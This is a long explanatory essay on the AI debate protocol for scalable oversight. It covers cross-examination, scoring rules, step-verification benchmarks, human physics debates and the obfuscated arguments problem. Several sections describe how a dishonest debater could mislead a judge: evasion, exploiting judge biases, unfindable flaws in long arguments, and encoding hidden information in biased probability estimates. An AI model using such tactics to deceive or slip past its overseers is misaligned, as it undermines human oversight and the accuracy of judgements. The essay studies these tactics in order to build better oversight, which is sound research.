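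These theorems assume ideal play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) lists debate with cross-examination among the methods that reach NEXP. By its definition, a method reaches a class if a person with limited time can run it so that any model playing optimally answers every problem in the class correctly. The person doesn't have to be able to verify the answers and trusts them only because they know the model is playing optimally. One commenter objected that no physical machine could play optimally on problems this hard, so the theorems don't establish that the machines people train would be safe. Another replied that knowing what ideal play would produce still helps, just as a proof that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy makes people trust it more, even though no real training run meets the proof's assumptions.

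By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had become less hopeful. They wrote that if the debaters can compute only for polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. In MA, every "yes" has a proof short enough to write out, which a fast checker can verify using random numbers. The colouring of 2³⁰⁰ points is far too long to write out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "recursive cross-examination" for something else, their circuit-checking protocol, which involves no saved copies.

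### Copies that must agree without being predictable

The researchers also suspected that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. A dishonest debater wants its copies to agree on what "displacement" means, so that nobody can quote a contradiction, but it also wants the opponent to be unable to predict their answer. These aims conflict when the opponent is also a copy.

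*Writeup* gives the example of two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose unless they both play the same move, and they can't agree on one in secret. If they each choose at random, they match only one time in three. If they follow a rule, the other team can work it out and play the winning move, and then the first team would do better with a different rule. Debaters trained under such incentives might keep changing tactics without settling on honest play.

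The games Feigenbaum describes avoid this problem by letting each player draw a complete plan at random before the game starts. If teammates could secretly draw one move for both of them, they would be playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which has an equilibrium where each move comes up a third of the time. But in a debate, a secret draw would also hide the copies' answers from the honest debater, who relies on predicting them to find the wrong step.

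### Fair randomness and hidden messages

Separate copies of the debaters can also stop a dishonest debater from choosing the random noise in a simulation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a protocol for this from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One debater estimates the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. Each debater then gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other. They add the two numbers, keep the fractional part, and set the bit to 1 if that part is no greater than the estimate. The fractional part is random as long as either number is, so neither debater can control it alone. The opponent can stop the debate to dispute an estimate. The judge then takes samples and rules against the estimate if it is off by more than a set margin.

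Holland and colleagues used a mathematical model to study the freedom that margin leaves the debater, who can shift each estimate slightly up or down and still win. The pattern of shifts can carry information to the judge about something unrelated to the question. A single round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the cross-examiner also look for shifts in the same direction across several rounds. This gives the debater less room but makes more work for the judge, and it doesn't guarantee that the transcript carries no hidden information. The debater in the model wins with a correct answer, so the finding is not about wrong verdicts.

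### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the researchers looked for rules that would create similar incentives. One was backtracking, in which the debate returns to the round a question was about if the answer surprises the questioner. The debater who gave the answer confirms it, and both replay the debate from there, with the questioner free to make different moves. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each side must have been able to predict every answer it wanted to use, so the effect is much the same as if the debaters had committed themselves at the start.

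Backtracking depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could backtrack repeatedly to stop the debate from finishing. In principle, a debate with backtracking could take exponentially long. The researchers accepted this for experiments, where they aimed to imitate rules that would work for AI systems. In the December 2020 version, debaters also tell each other as much as possible in advance about how they intend to answer.

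The other substitute, which the researchers had not tested when they proposed it, uses teams of two. One member of each team debates while the other waits outside. The debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. A debater can issue a challenge if they suspect that an opponent has changed an answer to suit the current state of the debate. The opponent's partner then comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to the statement in question, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, then tries to guess which answer came from the opponent's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenger's team. If the opponent really has shifted their meaning, the answers should differ predictably enough for the guess to be right well over half the time.

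Readers of *Writeup* soon pointed out that if the two answers are equivalent, a blind guess is still right half the time. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of persuading the judge could therefore raise that chance to 50% with a groundless challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and wrote that a groundless challenge should have only a tiny chance of success.

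A challenge also gives the challenger's partner a chance to read the debate so far. A debater who has given two conflicting accounts could call a challenge to let their partner know which one to support. Limiting each debate to one challenge wouldn't be enough, because the dishonest team could use it up before the honest team needed it.

A commenter suggested asking a yes-or-no question instead, with the challenger winning outright if the opponent and the opponent's partner answer differently. The challenger's partner then has nothing to guess and doesn't need to read the debate. But the challenger could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree, like a sophisticated version of whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. Another commenter pointed out that a team could agree to answer "yes" to everything, and the reply was that the challenger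 could then word the question so that "yes" supported their own case. Yes-or-no questions also detect less, since a debater can answer each one plausibly without having settled on a definite meaning.

In the team method that Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, any question about an earlier statement is answered by a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement. Debaters therefore have a reason to write clear notes about what they mean. The method removes the blind guess that could otherwise win the debate, though an honest debater could still suffer if their teammate misreads the notes.

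## How the judge decides the last step

The judge rules on the disputed claim once the debaters have named it and settled what it means. Under the 2019 rules, the judge reads the final claim, the objection to it, the sub-claims on each side and any answers quoted from cross-examination, with the earlier rounds as background. In the prime-counting debate, the judge can use the earlier rounds to see where the range from 6 to 10 came from, but they aren't a reason to reconsider who argued better about the primes up to 20.

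abramdemski (2020) asked in *How should AI debate be judged?* how this was meant to work, and Christiano replied that the team had since moved from the 2019 rules to ones it had not yet published. Under the newer rules, the debaters return to the larger claim after settling the smaller one. They may make new arguments, and one of them may now see that they should concede. A debater who took an untenable position on the larger claim eventually receives a penalty for it, in addition to whatever they won or lost on the smaller one.

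### Assuming that one debater is honest

The organisers also tell the judge that both debaters are trying to win, but that exactly one is trying to be helpful and make only true claims. Elsewhere, *Writeup* has the judge assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, which also covers debates in which both tell the truth.

The judge saves a lot of work by assuming that any claim both debaters accept is true. If both accept that a floating iceberg displaces its own weight of water, for example, the judge doesn't need to know any physics to rely on it. If the judge finds compelling evidence that one debater has lied or been misleading, that debater loses, however good the rest of their case looks. This rule helps because detecting a lie can be much easier than weighing two long arguments against each other.

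The assumption that one debater is honest holds in an experiment because the organisers assigned the roles. With two AI systems it may be false, but the researchers argued that this matters less than it seems. Suppose the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time. If two liars debate each other, at least one of them wins no more than half their debates and would do better by switching to honesty. Two liars are therefore not a stable outcome, and how the judge rules between them doesn't affect the best strategy.

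That argument is about where training should end up, and the researchers doubted whether training would get there. An AI system learns by small improvements. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a debater who misleads slightly less than before may not win more often, so training wouldn't reward the improvement. A commenter on *Writeup* thought training might still reward it somewhat. If debates often end when someone gets caught, the debater who lies more blatantly will usually get caught first. A debater with a catchable lie in every fifth statement gives the opponent an opening twice as early, on average, as one with a lie in every tenth. The commenter added that this depends on how judges treat irrelevant slips, because a debater who is caught will start arguing that the point doesn't matter.

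If one debater picks an answer first and the other has to pick a different one, a judge who knows the order will expect the first answer to be better and may accept weak arguments for it. Assigning the answers in advance or hiding who chose first avoids this.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a later essay by the person who asked Christiano the question, objects to the assumption itself. A judge who makes it must accept a debater's claims about huge computations until someone disproves them, which the essay calls strange behaviour. It proposes that the judge assess each claim on its merits instead. But the PSPACE result depends on the judge accepting unchallenged claims. Without that, the essay's argument reaches only NP, the problems whose answers a fast checker can verify when given a proof.

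### What a concession tells the judge

Under the 2019 rules, if a debate ends early because no challenged objections remain, the judge should assume that any conceded objection would more likely than not have succeeded if the debaters had argued it out, and that no other claim has an obvious flaw. The researchers were "pretty sure" that this was wrong.

In their example, the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning, so they gain from any objection with a better chance than that. This can mislead the judge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the objection is mistaken but the judge would accept it 25% of the time after a full round. Suppose also that conceding it would weaken the honest debater's argument, raising the opponent's chance of winning from 10% to 15%. The honest debater wins 75% of the time by challenging and 85% by conceding, so they concede. The judge then wrongly assumes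 that the objection would probably have succeeded.

Rewriting the instruction also changes how the debaters behave. If the judge counted concessions more heavily against the debater who made them, so that conceding left the honest debater with only a 70% chance of winning, that debater would challenge the objection instead. Concessions would then be stronger evidence of a real mistake. If the judge gave concessions less weight, debaters would concede more readily, and concessions would be weaker evidence. The judge can't interpret a concession without knowing how debaters decide whether to concede, and they decide by guessing how the judge will interpret it.

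Silence is just as hard to interpret. A losing debater should try almost anything, so if they raise no objection, probably nothing looks weak. But a debater with a 90% chance of winning may keep quiet about a real mistake if disputing it would be riskier than leaving it alone. The judge would need to know who is ahead to tell how much the silence means.

Christiano told abramdemski that what the judge infers from an unchallenged statement should depend on how much debate remains. If there is room for N more rounds and nobody challenges the statement, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it for N rounds. Christiano admitted that even after training, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much from such a dispute. With no rounds left, the judge can infer nothing from the lack of a challenge. Christiano wrote that what to conclude when two conflicting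 answers both survive was "basically the open research question".

The team told judges to assume both debaters' answers were reasonable. A debater whose supporting claims sounded no more reasonable than their opposites then usually lost to one whose claims were simple enough to establish. Christiano didn't think a lack of precision was holding the work back.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to score debates so that a debater does better by conceding honestly than by making a false rebuttal. After each turn, the judge says whether the new argument defeats the previous one. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes gets 0 for that turn. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after any turn, and a false rebuttal convinces the judge until the opponent answers it. If a refuted debater lost only 1 point, the false rebuttal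 would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, slightly more than conceding. With a 2-point loss, it earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. But if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one under any scoring. After a discussion in the comments, the author added a note acknowledging that the essay gives little argument for preferring these scores.

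### Scoring uncertain claims

Many claims are only probable. If the debate ends on one of them, having the judge pick a winner rewards exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The higher figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

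The proposed solution is a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. One such rule scores a debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. These scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

| | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true (98% of cases) | −0.0202 | −0.0001 |
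| Claim is false (2% of cases) | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Expected score | −0.098 | −0.184 |

Over 50 such claims, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 on each of the 49 that are true, nearly 1 point in all, and loses 5.3 on the one that is false. The honest debater therefore does better if training maximises the expected score instead of the number of wins. Their expected scores differ by about 0.086 per claim. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler distance between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

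In a debate, the judge decides whether the claim was true, and the scoring rule uses that ruling. Suppose a debater is 98% confident in a claim, and the judge rules wrongly 5% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The judge will then rule the claim true about 93% of the time, so the debater gets the best expected score by reporting 93%. The scoring rule rewards debaters for reporting how likely the judge is to rule the claim true, which matches their confidence in the claim only if the judge is reliable.

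Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose an honest debater knows that there are 8 primes up to 20 but hasn't counted either half of the range. The opponent claims five up to 10 and four above. The honest debater knows that at least one of these counts is wrong, but not which, and gives each a 50% chance of being right. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that the opponent's total of nine is correct, even though the honest debater knows it is wrong.

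Barnes and Christiano therefore have both debaters answer each sub-question in a series on the assumption that the debater who wrote the series answered the earlier ones correctly. The honest debater gives the first count a 50% chance of being right. If there were five primes up to 10, there would be only three above, so the second count gets 0%. The chance that both are right is then 0.5 × 0, or zero, which is what the honest debater believed from the start.

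### How small doubts add up

Each step in a long argument must be very reliable for the whole argument to be reliable. If 100 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, a judge would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step. The steps in a real argument are rarely independent, since several may rest on the same physical law. Without independence, the chance that all 100 steps are right could be anything from zero to 99%, even if each step is 99% likely to be right.

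A judge who sees only the last step can't easily tell whether it is 99% or 99.9% likely to be correct. Barnes and Christiano had this problem when they wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics questions. One argument tree already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

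Under the logarithmic rule, the judge must be very sure of a claim to favour the more confident debater. If one debater says 99.99% and the other says 96%, the first has the better expected score only if the claim is more than 99.3% likely to be true. A judge who is 98% sure would favour the second debater, even if the claim is certain.

### Whether a single step is easy to check

According to a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, debate requires every question with a correct answer to have a tree of sub-questions in which a human judge can verify every leaf. The judge must also be able to verify each larger answer given the answers to its sub-questions, and must never accept a wrong answer when those smaller answers are right.

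Mathematics should be a good place to test this, because a step in a proof either follows or it doesn't. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected three AI models' solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect.

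Annotators took 90 minutes on average to grade one solution, or almost ten minutes a step, and reviewing it took about another hour. They had official solutions, the internet and mathematical software. The judges in the OpenAI debates of August 2020 had five minutes and knew little physics.

The researchers then gave the same steps to 29 AI models. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Correct steps it accepted | Incorrect steps it caught |
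|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker models accepted nearly everything, so as debate judges they would nearly always side with whoever was defending the disputed step. GPT-5, the best of the 29 models, all from 2025 or earlier, would rule correctly about 87% of the time if half of the disputed steps were wrong. That is far below the 99% that some of the physics arguments required.

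Finding the first incorrect step was harder than judging steps one by one. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for that step directly, it identified it in 63% of the flawed solutions. It did better when they asked it to judge every step and took the first step it rejected as its answer.

*Hard2Verify* counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, even when the new reasoning is sound, so the verifier has to keep track of the whole solution. When a debate has narrowed to one step, the judge can accept the earlier steps, and one debater points out the alleged fault. This should make the ruling easier. But a dishonest debater can choose a false step because it looks convincing, whereas the mistakes in *Hard2Verify* arose naturally.

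Some of the mistakes that were missed were omissions. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. An open model from ByteDance accepted both steps, but the annotators caught the mistakes. An omission is hard to see in a step that contains no false statement. An objection that names the missing case would at least give the judge something specific to check.

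Longer reasoning helped more than majority voting. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 out of 100 on judging steps when it reasoned briefly and 75 when it reasoned at length. The score combines the two rates in the table so that a model can't do well by accepting every step. A majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made no meaningful difference.

Training can also improve a judge of single steps. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to write an analysis of each step before ruling on it. The model sees the problem, the reasoning so far and one new step, much as a debate judge does. It scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,500 solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. A similar model trained to give a verdict without an explanation scored 39.7.

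The researchers first had to decide what counts as a step. Splitting a solution at every blank line often separated a sentence from the equation it introduced, so the pieces made little sense alone. They taught the model that writes the solutions to divide them into parts that each had a single purpose. This cut the average number of parts per solution from 9.9 to 6.8 without making the model's answers less accurate. A leaf in a debate needs the same care, because even a short claim can be impossible to judge without the line before it.

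Xiong and colleagues labelled each training step by having the model finish the solution 16 times from that point and counting how often it reached the right answer. A valid step can therefore get a bad label if it leads into a calculation that the model usually gets wrong, and a mistaken step can get a good one if the model usually recovers. Pandit and colleagues criticise labels of this kind for measuring whether a step could lead to a correct answer instead of whether it is correct. People marked the ProcessBench solutions, so the improvement there does reflect better detection of mistakes, but a score of 61.9 means the judge still misses many first mistakes or rejects many sound solutions.

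## The human debates on physics questions and what they measured

The narrowing rules came from debates between people, because AI systems in 2019 could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed that two people who know a subject play the AI debaters while a layperson judges. The organisers, who already know the right answer, check whether the judge finds it.

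The paper warns that such tests can mislead. Experts are used to telling the truth and may be poor liars, so an honest debater's win over one is weak evidence about a trained AI system. A judge may also spot a lie from a pause or a tone of voice. Debate can't help a judge who has no way to check the claims, such as when only the debaters saw how a coin landed.

Researchers at OpenAI had already tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. One was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so he or she never corrected it. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

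That debate was about how fast a quantum computer could tell whether any setting of N yes-or-no inputs makes a circuit output "yes". The liar claimed about N² steps were enough, while the honest debater said the number very probably grows exponentially. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia accurately, and everything else they wrote could be a lie.

The central dispute was about amplitudes, the numbers quantum mechanics assigns to possible states. Squaring their sizes gives probabilities, which must add up to 1. The liar's algorithm took a little from one amplitude and added the same amount to another. With amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the squares are 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the first to the second makes both 0.7, and the squares add up to 0.98. The honest debater quoted the rule about probabilities to show that the step was impossible. The liar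 replied that a later measurement would restore the total, and the honest debater answered that the laws of physics have to hold before the measurement too.

All the judges identified the liar, including several who only read the transcript. The debaters had reached a small, checkable contradiction after a number of tangents, even though no rule required them to. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* presents the transcript as an illustration rather than real data.

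### From crowd workers to a 90% target

Barnes and her colleagues first planned a more conventional experiment. They would show transcripts of the early free-text debates to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines.

The easier baseline to beat was how often judges chose the right answer before reading anything. The harder one was how often they chose it after reading a single explanation, which might support the correct answer or an incorrect one. If half the explanations supported wrong answers, a judge who believed all of them would be right half the time. A debate that couldn't beat the harder baseline would be no better than hearing from one expert who might be lying.

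According to *Writeup*, it was hard to get good judgements from Mechanical Turk workers, even after screening, because they tried to finish as fast as possible. The team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. So the crowd workers' carelessness wasn't the whole problem, though *Writeup* doesn't report how many of these judges there were or how often they were wrong.

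The team then dropped the statistical comparisons and aimed for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted the experimenters and participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. A gain of a few percentage points over a baseline would not have shown that honesty had the systematic advantage in practice that it has in theory.

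A high target is also quick to test, at least when a set of rules falls well short of it. If judges are right 90% of the time, they should give four or more wrong verdicts in ten independent debates only about 1% of the time, so that many failures would be enough to reject a set of rules.

Showing that the rules meet the target takes much longer. Judges who are right 80% of the time still have about an 11% chance of judging ten out of ten debates correctly. To show with 95% confidence that accuracy is above 90%, the team would have needed 29 correct verdicts in a row.

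Most of the work was at the first stage. The researchers ran debates mainly among themselves because the rules still had many easily found faults. When a debate failed, they tried to describe the fault exactly, then changed the rules and ran another debate. They planned to use harder questions, run more debates and offer a bounty for breaking the rules if the rules held up. In one debate, about Bernoulli's principle, Barnes played both sides. Playing both sides can expose a bad rule, but it can't show how often the rule would fail with two independent debaters.

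The project could also have succeeded by producing a clear failure, such as a question on which a dishonest strategy reliably won. Finding rules that survived every human attack would have been less conclusive because, as *Writeup* acknowledges, those rules might still fail against debaters more skilled than any person.

### Choosing questions that fool a careful judge

The team tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge could see only in short quotes, then settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems in areas from mechanics to relativity. These problems use concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, and the researchers thought debate would eventually have to cope with such concepts.

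A good question was one that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. The experimenters had to understand it well enough to follow which claims were false and how the parts of each argument fit together. There couldn't be a simple, decisive argument for the right answer, because they wanted to study problems that combine several lines of reasoning. The question also couldn't require much formal math.

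The debaters' knowledge of the answer had to come from understanding the problem, and a question about slinkies, the coiled toy springs, didn't meet this requirement. Videos showed exactly what a slinky does, but the debaters and experimenters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of why. An honest debater could only have said that the videos settled the matter. The researchers didn't expect debate to work for this kind of knowledge, which has no chain of reasoning to break into sub-claims.

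Finally, the question needed one clearly right answer. Several promising questions failed because they left something unspecified, which the researchers discovered when they tried to write the dishonest argument and found it quite reasonable. The neutral "question-definer" introduced later could fill such gaps. Barnes and Christiano didn't want the debates to be about how to interpret the puzzle, since that difficulty came mostly from the experimental setup.

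The researchers described their ideal question as "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". Such questions are useful for finding out what is wrong with a debate. But because the team chose them for their difficulty, even a carefully measured success rate on them would not have shown how well debate works on a typical question.

### Choosing judges who reason well but don't know the answer

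The researchers also had trouble with workers recruited through Positly, another online service, whose judgements were poor at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a short test of attentiveness and critical reasoning, and a quiz of physics problems much easier than the ones in the debates. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one of the easy physics problems wrong.

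The second condition excludes people who might solve the debate problem by themselves. If the judge already knows the answer, a correct verdict doesn't show whether the debate helped. Together, the two conditions select people who can follow an argument but probably couldn't have produced it.

The verdicts therefore come from an unusually careful group. Selecting judges may also do more than reduce noise. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, debate may help good judges reach conclusions they couldn't reach alone, but worsen the biases of poor judges, because debaters learn to exploit those biases. The paper suggests that a threshold of ability may separate these outcomes, but calls this only an intuition.

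### Little testing on mathematics

The team tested debate very little on mathematics. *Writeup* says the researchers were "fairly confident that debate will work fine for formal mathematics" and mostly wanted to investigate fuzzier reasoning. It refers to the proofs by Irving and colleagues, which put no limit on the debaters' computing power. The researchers cite no trials in which people debated a mathematical proof.

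Most of the mathematical examples in their posts are illustrations. The count of primes up to 20 shows how the rules work, and the computation with states too large to describe shows why ambiguity is a problem. The posts don't describe using either to measure how well judges decide. The August 2020 question set did include a few probability and statistics puzzles and paradoxes, alongside some of the harder problems from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*.

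The human debates therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a lay judge could settle a dispute over a real proof. The expert annotators for *Hard2Verify* needed almost ten minutes per step, and the OpenAI team wanted a judge to need no more than that for a whole debate.

### What the team published

By August 2020, the team wanted outsiders to attack the protocol. Barnes asked for people who were good at physics, skilled at argument and deception, and convinced that a dishonest strategy should be able to win. This addressed the worry that experts are bad at lying. The team also offered $30 an hour for people to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more.

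The team planned to start with a few attackers and fix any faults in the experimental setup. If the attackers couldn't break the debate rules themselves, the team would recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Barnes expected the debater with the better answer to win if they understood why it was better and had practised the honest strategy a little. The post announced the test and reported no results.

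*Writeup* and *Debate update* don't report what share of debates judges decided correctly, so they don't show whether any version of the rules reached the 90% target. They also don't compare judges' accuracy with and without recursion. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a "slightly strong word" for what she had been doing, and that it was more like fiddling around with people pretending to be AI models and seeing what happened when they played strategically.

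The team published an account of how debates failed, with examples, along with the rule changes that followed and several trees of claims for the physics questions. A single transcript in which the dishonest debater avoids a question is enough to show that free-text debate allows evasion, but it can't show how often evasion changes the verdict or how much a new rule reduces evasion.

The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. *Writeup* says that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but the people who made that judgement had designed the rule and often took part in the debates. To measure the effect of recursion, they would have had to give similar judges the same questions under both sets of rules, and the posts report no such comparison.

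### An experiment on judging one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by the research organisation Ought, gives figures on a closely related question, whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones when each person sees only one step.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false. Either way, they then argued for the claim using sub-claims and quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

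Some judges saw one sub-claim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the sub-claims were true. None of them saw the review or the rest of the argument. At least four people judged each step in the arguments that Ought analysed. Ought combined their answers and accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Each claim also appeared in two simpler versions, one with no evidence and one with quotes but no sub-claims. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false.

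| | Claim alone | Claim and quotes | Claim, sub-claims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per argument | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The counts in the first two columns add up to 51, the number of claims in the full dataset, although Ought says it restricted the analysis to 49. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate, so judging isolated steps distinguished some good arguments from bad ones.

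Breaking the argument into sub-claims added little. Judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than in the version that had only quotes. Ought says the results don't show whether the two versions really differ.

The percentages are also inflated, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' answers after seeing the data, and did so separately for each version. For the arguments with sub-claims, it used a value close to the lowest probability that any judge gave a step, and accepted the step if this was above 23%, so one sceptical judge could cause a whole argument to be rejected. Under three other ways of combining the answers, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%.

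This strict rule was useful because most judges tended to believe what they read. The average answer for most steps was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so the verdict depended heavily on which judge's answer counted.

The strict rule wrongly rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Some wrong rejections are hard to avoid when every step has to pass, because small doubts about each step add up. In a debate, the debaters would choose one step for the judge to rule on, so the judge's mistakes about the other steps wouldn't matter. Ought's experiment tested how well people judge isolated steps, but it didn't have debaters search for the step worth judging.

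### Why the judges went wrong

Ought examined the nine false claims that were accepted under a more lenient way of combining the answers. In eight, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together they sound convincing, but they don't show that the reviewer was glad the political statement had spread. The reviewer was in fact glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread.

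The second expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotes, and no sentence in the review mentioned the missing evidence. Under the OpenAI rules, the expert could have objected in a few words that the sub-claims didn't support the conclusion. Ought proposed letting experts make their own claims in future rebuttals.

Quotes could also mislead when separated from the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotes used to support it, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The full review made their age clear, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quote did so as clearly. The judges lacked the context that would have settled the meaning, much as they did in the debates about what an iceberg displaces.

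The same analysis found 12 true claims that the method had rejected. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of these rejections. Other claims were hard to support with a few quotes because the evidence was spread through the review. For example, a reviewer may make it clear over a long paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.

Ought calls the analysis exploratory and lists several other weaknesses. Its own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they looked for claims that suited a tree with one layer of sub-claims. Some judges assessed several steps of the same argument, though Ought excluded answers from people who said this had influenced them. Judges who assessed a main claim from its sub-claims could see up to 600 characters, while those who saw the claim with only quotes could see up to 400. Even with that advantage,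 the arguments with sub-claims did little better.

### Debates about long texts

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual way of testing debate as "sandwiching". Researchers give non-experts a method for supervising an AI system and test whether it raises them to expert level. Reading comprehension is a common substitute for real expertise, because anyone who has read a long text knows more about it than someone who hasn't.

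Researchers have used this setup to test written arguments without narrowing the debate to one disputed step. People who knew a long text wrote one argument for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and one for a wrong answer. People who hadn't read the whole text then chose between them. The arguments didn't make their choices more accurate, but short passages that other people selected from the text did.

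Neither side could reply in this test, so nobody could point out a false sub-claim or ask what a phrase meant. The judge had to weigh two complete cases. The OpenAI rules were meant to replace that task with a ruling on one small claim.

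## Long arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

One of the physics puzzles was about two pipes squirting water. If the water loses no energy on the way, both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. Barnes, who played both sides of a debate on this puzzle, was confident of that answer, so the honest debater defended it and the dishonest debater had to argue that one pipe squirts farther.

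*Writeup* gives the argument Barnes found for the dishonest side:

1. According to the Bernoulli principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, as long as its height stays the same.
2. Applied to this puzzle, the principle suggests that the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. The water from that pipe therefore squirts farther.

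Barnes, the honest debater, was fairly sure that something was wrong with the argument. Friction might make two real pipes differ, but the Bernoulli principle assumes no loss of energy, so it can't explain a difference that depends on friction. Still, she couldn't say where the flaw was. The rules required objections to target a particular claim or inference, and if neither debater could show a flaw in an argument, the judge was supposed to treat it as correct.

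The judge might still have preferred the perpetual-motion argument, which is simpler and perhaps more convincing. The researchers didn't want to rely on that preference, because the judge would again be comparing two whole arguments.

Cross-examination doesn't help much either. It can catch a dishonest debater who switches between two meanings of a word, but here a saved copy of the debater could answer every question consistently without being able to identify the wrong step.

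In 2019 the team called this the long computation problem and worried that a dishonest debater could use it to force a draw. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were calling it the obfuscated arguments problem and wrote that they had no fix.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

An obfuscated argument meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps make it invalid.
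- It is so long that a search without clues is unlikely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

When neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument, the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The problem is worse because a dishonest debater can reply to an honest argument in the same way. If the argument for a correct conclusion is long and would fail if even a few of its steps were wrong, the dishonest debater can say that it contains a fatal mistake but that they don't know where.

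Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely enough to trust it, and another who disagrees. Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge tell the two cases apart, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so are almost all the steps of the obfuscated one.

One more condition is that the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. That claim is easy to defend for a two-line proof, but for a long argument it may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. They may also know it only from experience with many similar arguments, and they can't turn that experience into sub-claims for a judge to check.

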